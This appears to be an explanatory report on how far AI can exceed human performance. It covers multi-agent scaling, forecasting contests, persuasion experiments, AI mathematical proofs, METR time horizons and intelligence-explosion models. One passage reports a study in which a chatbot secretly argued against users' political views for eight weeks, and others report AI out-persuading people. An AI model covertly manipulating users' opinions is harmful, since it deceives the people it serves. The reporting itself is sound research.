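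| Share of the project that must wait | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 909 |

Once thinking is fast, shortening the wait for experiments speeds up research far more than thinking even faster does. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect the largest gains in subjects such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones in drug development and particle physics. Genewein and colleagues add that even purely digital researchers would have to wait for large computer experiments, which also limits how much AI can speed up AI research.

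The formula assumes the project stays the same. A team with plenty of thinking time could redesign the project to need fewer experiments, which could reduce the year of waiting to a few months. Some waiting would remain, and the formula would apply to the new plan.

Some tasks also can't start until others are finished. 科学网 describes a project led by researchers at Tsinghua University that formalised four theorems from the classification in about seven months. Running independent tasks at the same time made it 4.2 times faster. The full network had 30,298 statements, and its longest chain of dependent statements was 458 levels long. If every statement took equally long and had to wait for the ones it relied on, even an unlimited number of agents could make the work only about 66 times faster. Mathematicians can partly avoid this limit because Lean lets them use a statement before anyone has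 proved it, but biologists have to run an experiment before they can use its result.

Waiting for people to approve decisions also causes delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the last century happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that he and his colleagues would have chosen a much riskier course if they'd had only 24 hours to decide. If AI systems work much faster than their supervisors, the supervisors can either slow the work down or check less of it.

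### What more agents add

Martin and colleagues' run with 1,000 agents was a second attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem, and it finished about nine times as fast as the first. If the first team had 50 agents, the second was 20 times as large, so speed grew much less than team size. The second team also had a newer model and 47 lemmas (intermediate results) that the first had already proved, but it wrote only a third as many tokens and had no researcher directing it. The comparison therefore gives only a rough idea of how much a larger team helps.

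When many agents answer the same question instead of dividing up the work, copies of a model may add almost nothing because they make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured this in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using the earlier formula for effective experts. If the agreement between answers, ρ, stays the same as the team grows, the effective number of agents cannot exceed 1/ρ. With ρ at 0.5, for example, a million agents are equivalent to at most two independent ones.

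In their experiments, 30 agents that debated a hard multiple-choice test gave answers about as varied as those of a single agent. On arithmetic word problems, 30 debating agents were equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, compared with about 6 when each agent reconsidered its answer without seeing the others'. Debate improved many individual answers, but mostly because it made the agents reconsider. On the word problems, agents that saw irrelevant answers improved about as much. The experiments used mostly small models. Agreement is also harmless when the shared answer is right, but Bertalanič and Fortuna found a similar limit when they counted only whether answers were right or wrong.

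Adding agents can even make the results worse. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance typically rose to a peak and then fell, while token use grew with the square of the number of agents. One model's accuracy on logical reasoning fell by about 27% as the team grew from one agent to eight.

Mixing different models seems to help more than adding copies. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that two diverse agents matched or outperformed 16 identical ones across seven tests. Bertalanič and Fortuna also found that using mixed teams was the only change they tried that got past the ceiling.

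Larger models show the same tendency in more realistic work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another experiment, agents sharing a system with limited capacity all flooded it with requests. In one run they submitted 2.4 million jobs, and the system accepted only 117. Each agent's choice might have worked if the others had chosen differently.

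Teams did better when their members could work separately. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws, sharing a forum and reviewing each other's findings. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the team found were in parts of the code that the independent agents had not been told to search. In the parts that both searched, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The team's main advantage may therefore have been its freedom to choose where to look.

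When agents had to build on each other's code, the share of their work that ended up in the finished game fell as teams grew from 10 to 80 agents. The drop was steep for older models. Some newer models avoided it by rarely working on the same files. Only the newest, Sonnet 5, both shared files and combined its work successfully, though its games were bad, as were all the others.

Agents can also fail to pool what they know. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, and spread the decisive facts among the agents. Groups running Mythos 5, one of its strongest models, chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Human groups make this mistake too, tending to discuss what everyone already knows. Copies of a model could in principle avoid it by sharing their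 entire memories, but these agents had to persuade each other in words, as people do.

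## How much room there is above human performance

Adding agents, or making them faster, puts AI further ahead of people only where a better result is possible. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can do better. In chess, there is room for improvement of at least several hundred rating points above human play. For most tasks, nobody knows how much room there is, because nobody has seen a perfect performance.

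### Limits that apply to any mind

Physics limits how much any machine can compute. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. The largest supercomputers weigh hundreds of tonnes and perform around 10^18, so this limit has no practical importance yet.

Some problems would still take too long to solve. Chess has about 5 × 10^44 legal positions, by the computer scientist John Tromp's estimate. A machine that examined 10^18 of them a second would need about a billion times the age of the universe to finish. But many supposed limits on computation are only conjectures. Genewein and colleagues mention that in 2026 AI systems produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size.

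Chaos limits prediction, as in the weather forecasts mentioned earlier. If an error starts at size e and doubles every d days, it reaches size E after

t = d × log₂(E/e)

With a doubling time of two days, instruments a thousand times more precise would extend a forecast by only about 20 days.

Missing information can be an absolute barrier. Suppose two people encrypt a message with a random key as long as the message, and use the key only once. Every possible message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well, so no eavesdropper can work out the right one. Missing information can also limit historical forecasts. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who imagined a world in which Hitler, Stalin and Mao had each been conceived as a girl. That would almost certainly have changed the course of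 the twentieth century, but nobody could have worked out how from the sex of three embryos.

### The best possible agent

The Legg–Hutter score described earlier has a highest possible value. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define the score of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ.

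Hutter also defined the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. Before each action, AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n). It then picks the action with the highest expected reward. If it has seen 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, it gives a high probability to 0 coming next, because "repeat 01" is a shorter program than any that follows the same pattern and then breaks it.

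Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to determine which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. Even a version limited to programs of up to 100 bits would have to run about 10^30 of them before each action.

AIXI also can't predict a fair coin or read a message encrypted with a random key. It is the best agent on average, but that average depends on the programming language used to measure the environments. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen language can make AIXI behave terribly. A realistic task that takes a thousand bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−1,000) in that average, so an agent could become vastly better at the task without noticeably changing its score. AIXI therefore shows that there is a maximum score, but we can't use it to make a useful estimate of how far below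 the maximum people are.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

The limits in principle are also little help in judging how far AI can get beyond people in practice. Perfect chess is out of reach, but a free program on an ordinary computer plays far better than any human.

The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argued that prediction sets a tighter limit than this suggests. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes his argument that uncertainty builds up as a forecaster looks further ahead, until more computing power no longer helps. He concluded that there is a limit to how intelligent anything can be, because an agent can't choose well between actions whose results it can't predict.

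Kaj Sotala's main evidence that people are not close to this limit was a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The best participants, who became known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. They had no secret information and usually no special knowledge of the subject, so public information allowed much more accurate predictions than the others made.

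This shows that typical forecasters have room to improve, but not that superforecasters do. Sotala's essay also reports Tetlock's earlier finding that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Political events that far ahead may be so unpredictable that skill hardly helps.

Even where prediction is poor, better decisions can add up. Kahneman and Klein cited poker and warfare as very uncertain activities that still reward skill. A gambler who wins 51% of even-money bets can't predict any one of them, but has about a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000. People can also sometimes control the effects of events they can't predict. Nobody knows whether it will rain on a given day next year, but a builder can put up a roof that keeps the rain out.

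In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested a more practical way to think about limits. He proposed asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning, in economists' terms, the extra output from adding more of it while everything else stays the same. He also asked what else limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. These limits included data, the speed of the physical world, chaotic systems, laws and customs, and the laws of physics. He expected that intelligent systems would find ways around many of them over time, for instance by designing faster experiments, but not around the laws of physics.

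Amodei's approach gives no numbers, but it helps identify what limits progress on a task. Genewein and colleagues warn that even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent and might be unable to cure ageing.

### Forecasting

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accepted that AI far exceeds people at chess but expected this to happen in relatively few real-world tasks. They argued that in other tasks, much of the remaining error is unavoidable and trained people are already close to the limit. For example, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

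The forecasting website Metaculus runs a regular contest that bears on the first prediction. In spring 2026 ten professional forecasters with strong records on the site answered 99 questions on subjects from elections to petrol prices. Ten AI systems, or bots, answered the same questions. Metaculus had picked those ten by their results on other questions, so a bot couldn't get into the team through luck on the shared ones. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. When the answer was yes, the bots' score was

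100 × ln(bots' probability/professionals' probability)

In the second quarter of 2025, forecasting bots scored an average of about −20 against professional forecasters, which is like giving an event a 49% chance when the professionals gave it 60%. By summer 2026, their average was −0.26, which is like giving it 59.8% (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
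|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The last interval is a rough calculation from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson gives. It means either side could really have been ahead by several points. The professionals also did better as individuals, with four of the ten beating every bot. In spring they had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had an hour and a half.

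Narayanan and Kapoor's claim predicts a tie, but a tie would also occur at the moment when improving bots passed the professionals. The scores alone can't distinguish these two cases, because forecasting has no absolute scale and a contest can only show who did better on the same questions. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

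Comparing the two teams' forecasts question by question is one way to tell whether they tied because both have reached the limit of possible accuracy or because one is overtaking the other. If both were making the best possible use of the same information, they would give almost the same probabilities. If they often disagree and tie only on average, each team is missing something. An average of their forecasts might then beat both, which would prove that neither had reached the limit.

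Later seasons will also help, but slowly. If there were a ceiling near human performance, the score would stay near zero as the models improved, but if the models were overtaking humans, it would become positive. With the summer's margin of error, it would take about five seasons to establish a true lead of three points.

In spring, Metaculus ran eight models with both ordinary and high reasoning effort, and all eight did better with high effort, which uses more computation. Those bots still had room to improve, but they were weaker than the best ones. The same result among the leading bots would be much better evidence against a ceiling.

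Prediction markets, where people bet on events, offer some evidence for a ceiling. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, gives forecasters the current market price on some questions. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of 527 forecasters had improved on that price, after allowing for the number of comparisons, though one bot and the median superforecaster came close. But a market price isn't a fixed limit, because a forecaster who could reliably beat it would have a reason to bet, and the bets would move the price towards that forecaster's view.

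The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the finding in *Not So Fast*, arguing that an AI anchored to market prices follows the market even when it overreacts to news. The company has an interest in the answer, but its complaint that Metaculus asks only short-term questions is fair.

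In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thought language models were close to the best human forecasters. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete. When he wrote the 2026 piece, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, and AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that bots finished first and second. People have therefore lost their lead in short-term forecasting, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held up so far, because no one has shown that AI can go far beyond people.

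### Persuasion

Their view of persuasion has held up less well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it in typed messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rate it again. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with an unrelated chat.

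| Persuader | Average shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

In the first study, the AI's lead over the elite debaters was larger than the debaters' lead over random members of the public. The debaters' coaching included practice against the AI and a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by only about one point, which could be chance. None of the 275 people tested was estimated to be as persuasive as the AI.

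The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. It then made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely tracked how far opinion moved, and whether the claims were true seemed to matter much less.

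Human persuaders therefore performed far below what is possible on this task, but mainly because they can't type fast enough. In Bostrom's terms, the AI was a speed superintelligence and showed no sign of being a quality superintelligence. Its lead might be smaller in a spoken conversation, where a listener can take in only a limited number of words a minute.

The experiment also didn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction exactly, since agreeing with a policy isn't the same as acting against one's own interests. A later study came slightly closer by letting people give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Giving away pennies is a very small sacrifice, so the result doesn't show that AI could talk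 people into serious harm.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Persuasion also depends on the opportunity to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. This suggests that a large advantage in a focused debate may have little effect on people using a chatbot for something else, though the study had no human persuaders and so doesn't measure the gap between AI and human ability.

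### Famous problems in mathematics

Mathematics has provided the clearest evidence of room above human performance, because everyone who has tried an open problem has failed to solve it. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). Sendhil Mullainathan thinks such a disproof added small new abstractions to ideas already in the literature.

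By July, someone using Anthropic's Fable model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture was that if a map moves points using polynomial formulas and multiplies small volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, then it has an inverse that also uses polynomials. A counterexample is a set of polynomials, so understanding it requires no new concepts. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to have been found by brute force.

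Progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, took longer and involved more human help. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. By October, AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had been able to make sense of that proof, unlike other recent ones.

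The full proof followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician working with Claude, had proposed combining two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting and had found the right place to apply them. Claude then supplied much of the rest, including techniques outside Alpöge's expertise. The argument derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov developed in the 1960s for a related problem, and it uses many published theorems. Most of the concepts were known, but nobody had combined them in this way.

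The first version was not the best possible. It filled about 17 million lines of Lean, the proof-checking language. Five days later, a group at Anthropic, also using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Both versions passed Rubinstein's checks, and Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the Lean community announced its full confidence in the original.

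On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settled the invariant subspace problem. The question is whether every well-behaved linear operation on a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found an operation that doesn't, and that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument. Mathematicians had built such examples in other kinds of space decades earlier, so the type of answer was familiar. The proof is also too short to contain a large new theory.

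One objection is that AI may have solved whichever famous problems happened to suit it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's reply that for decades beforehand, people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He adds that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it around 2035. This is a good reply for one problem, but it doesn't tell us how many others AI has tried and failed to solve. The proof was also the joint work of a mathematician and an AI.

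The four results show that mathematics had a lot of room above human performance, even without new fundamental concepts. The missing step was often a construction or combination that people could check once they had it. Three months before the proof, Claude's failure at the Riemann hypothesis might have looked like evidence of a limit.

### Ordinary work and easy questions

Models that solve famous problems can still fall short at routine professional work. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own research. On every task, all six fell below the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a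 data centre.

On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking them to check their output wouldn't have caught these faults. The test was narrow because a single organisation graded the work by its own standards, some of which may be matters of taste, though most employers judge work in much the same way.

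*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 questions that people find easy. The researchers based them on questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and slightly changed versions of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

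Small error rates matter in long tasks. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets through five steps without a mistake about 86% of the time, but fifty steps only about 22% of the time. In a formal proof, a proof checker would catch the mistakes and let the model try again, but in a research report an early mistake may go unnoticed and spoil everything that depends on it.

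*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The mathematical proofs and Epoch's test fit this well. The persuasion results fit less well, because AI was clearly ahead even though no program can check whether an argument is convincing. A gap in current performance also doesn't show that the two kinds of task differ in how much room there is above human performance. Nobody knows how good a research report could be, and models may be behind on open-ended work mainly because developers have no reliable way to score it in training.

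### Where to expect a large gap

A verifier, meaning a reliable way to check answers, is the best sign that AI will go far beyond people at a task, provided that there is room to do better than people. Noughts and crosses has a perfect verifier, but people can already play it perfectly. The information that determines a good answer also has to be available. A mathematical statement contains everything needed to settle it, while much of what will decide an election six months away hasn't happened yet. AI should therefore be able to surpass people by much more at writing faster software than at predicting next year's share prices.

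AI should also be able to far outperform people at tasks that strain human attention, memory or speed, even without a verifier. Typed debate is one example, and checking a million pages of contracts for contradictions would probably be another. AI has much less room to improve on people at tasks they find effortless. Someone who counts four chairs in a photograph already has the right answer, so AI can at best match them.

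Poor human performance is harder to interpret. Sotala's essay reproduces psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions in which experts perform well, such as accountants and weather forecasters, and badly, such as parole officers and stock brokers. The second group might do badly because the outcomes are unpredictable, in which case AI will do little better, or because they rarely find out whether they were right. A parole officer sees a limited number of cases and may never learn how most of them turned out, but a model could train on the records of millions. If those records contain a usable pattern, AI could far outperform human experts at a task their failures had made look impossible.

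## How forecasters put numbers on systems above human level

Forecasters need a scale that covers both people and AI to predict when AI will pass people and by how much. Most of their scales use units based on human performance, such as the hours a task takes a skilled worker or the gap in skill between an ordinary professional and the best one. These units become harder to interpret once no person can do what the AI does.

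### Tasks measured in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, mostly in software. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, so a model might finish a five-hour task in minutes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

METR first paid people to attempt the tasks, with up to eight hours for each. According to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times. If one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the task counts as √(2 × 8), or 4 hours. METR then runs a model on every task and fits a curve, which can be written as

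P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. METR reads an 80% horizon off the same curve, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains. If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of only 10.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
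|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, early 2025 | 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | about a work week |

The last figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 40-hour horizon would grow to about 400 hours in a year and 4,000 in two years. A person working full time would need two years to finish a 4,000-hour task, and in that time the models' horizons would grow about a hundredfold.

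METR already has trouble measuring long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from about 3 to 12 hours. The results also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

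Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

The method fails for tasks that nobody can do. Mathematicians worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years without proving it, so there is no human completion time to put into the formula. Averaging only the successes also distorts the scale for tasks that few people can do. If one person in ten solves a problem in 4 hours and the other nine run out of time, the problem counts as a 4-hour task, the same as a routine job that everyone finishes in 4 hours.

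Even an infinite time horizon wouldn't necessarily mean superhuman ability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails. If a system's chance of getting through an hour without a mistake rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, its average time between mistakes rises from 10 hours to 100 to 1,000. At 100%, the average time becomes infinite, but the system is only perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. It might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems.

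METR added tasks that depend more on judgement in its November 2026 update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon of a work week therefore describes tasks with checkable answers, not all the work a person does in a week.

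### One scale from many benchmarks

A benchmark, or standard test, stops being useful once the best models score nearly 100%, so a single benchmark can track progress for only a few years. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues join many benchmarks into one scale. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fit these numbers so that

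expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

comes as close as possible to the real scores. Suppose an easy benchmark has D = 2, a hard one has D = 6, and both have α = 1. A model with C = 4 would score 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one, while a model with C = 6 would score 98% and 50%. Models that take both benchmarks show how far apart the two are in difficulty. Researchers can then compare an old model that took only the easy benchmark with a new one that took only the hard one. Genewein and colleagues consider this a sound way to extrapolate from a mixture of tests.

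People can go on the same scale if they take enough of the benchmarks. If the best person had C = 5 and a model had C = 7, then on a benchmark with D = 5 and α = 1, the person would score 50% and the model 88%. The model's odds of a correct answer would be about 7.4 (e²) times the person's. Researchers could test this prediction on a new benchmark of the same kind.

A score 40% higher wouldn't mean that the model was 40% more intelligent, because the scale's zero point is as arbitrary as it is for Elo ratings. It also wouldn't mean that the model was ahead at everything. The formula gives each test-taker a single number, which hides how unevenly AI's abilities compare with people's. A person's place on the scale would therefore depend heavily on which benchmarks the researchers included. As with FrontierMath, measuring a lead over everyone would require questions that no person has answered.

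The choice of scale also affects forecasts. Ord points out that chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Both are correct, because Elo is a logarithm of those odds. The joined scale is also based on log-odds, so whether AI progress is speeding up, and by how much, depends partly on the scale used.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023 on three of four measures, including its combined scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The data fit best with one straight line for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for models trained to reason before answering. But several other curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

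### The distance from a typical professional to the best

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines superintelligence using the differences between people. A system qualifies if its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. For one task, the number of units is

(AI − best human)/(best human − median professional)

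and the threshold is 2.

The persuasion experiment described earlier gives a rough example. The AI moved opinion by 13.9 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and coached elite debaters by 9.7. If the canvassers represent the median professional and the coached debaters represent the best humans, the AI's lead is (13.9 − 9.7)/(9.7 − 6.9), or 1.5 units. With the debaters' score of 8.3 before coaching, the lead is 5.6/1.4, or 4 units. The same AI therefore falls short of the threshold if we use the debaters' score after coaching and passes it easily if we use their score before, even though the coaching may have had no real effect.

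The choice of scale can matter even more. In chess, suppose a typical professional is rated 2500, the rating required for the grandmaster title. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating is 382 points higher, and Stockfish's is 910 points above Carlsen's, so Stockfish's lead over Carlsen is about 2.4 times Carlsen's lead over the professional. Chess ratings measure the logarithm of a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent. If we measure the odds themselves, Stockfish's lead is about 210 times Carlsen's, and neither scale is obviously the right one.

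Some scales don't have room for two units above the best person. If the median professional answers 70% of questions correctly and the best person answers 90%, the unit is 20 percentage points, and a superintelligence would have to answer 130% correctly, which is impossible. On a log-odds scale, it would need only 99.3%. Changing the scale doesn't help with noughts and crosses, because the median and best players are equally good and the unit is zero.

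The unit also depends on how many people do the job. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand professionals should be about 3.2 standard deviations above the median, and the best of a million about 4.9. If a profession grew from a thousand people to a million, the threshold for superintelligence would rise by about half, even if the typical member was no better than before.

The definition is still useful as a rough description, because it conveys that a superintelligence should make the best human look ordinary. It can also give a usable number for a single task with an agreed scale and a specified group of people. But two units in chess aren't equivalent to two units in persuasion, so we shouldn't average them or draw a forecast line through them.

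The project's forecasts mostly use milestones that avoid this unit. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The next milestone is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Both milestones mark the point where AI passes people, so they don't measure how much further it goes.

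### AI that speeds up AI research

Other forecasts model what happens when AI systems improve their successors. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine much better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so would cause an "intelligence explosion". Ord's paper starts from the usual equation for this feedback:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it grows, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines the shape of the growth, because each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take:

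| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

When r is 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that the equation reaches infinity after about 41 months. Ord knows of nobody in the field who expects this to happen literally. The question is whether the equation describes a long stretch of progress before something stops that progress.

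The value of r depends on diminishing returns. Economists often assume that progress grows as the amount of research labour raised to a power λ, which is 1 or less because researchers duplicate each other's work. A second number, β, describes how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and A measures how efficiently it uses them, then doubling A doubles the labour. This gives

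r = 1 + λ − β

so growth speeds up only if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If the two values are swapped, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes longer than the last. A small error in either estimate can therefore turn a forecast of an explosion into one of a slowdown.

This kind of model describes more labour, but not necessarily better thinking. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion". In Bostrom's terms, it might produce a collective superintelligence but not a quality superintelligence.

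Ord's main contribution concerns how long each loop takes, from one AI system to an improved successor. He proves that however large the improvement in each loop, growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time per loop shrinks towards zero fast enough. Ray Solomonoff, an AI pioneer, imagined in 1985, for example, that AI systems doing research would take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they would need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years. But if no loop can take less than three months, the doublings stop speeding up at that point. Speed then grows 16-fold a year but never becomes infinite.

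Real improvement loops vary greatly in length. Changing the software around a model can take seconds, improving pretraining takes months, and replacing the machines that make advanced chips can take decades. The quickest kinds of change would probably soon stop yielding improvements if nothing else changed. Ord therefore thinks a likely course is steady exponential growth at the pace of human research, then acceleration as AI takes over the work, then faster but steady growth, and finally a plateau.

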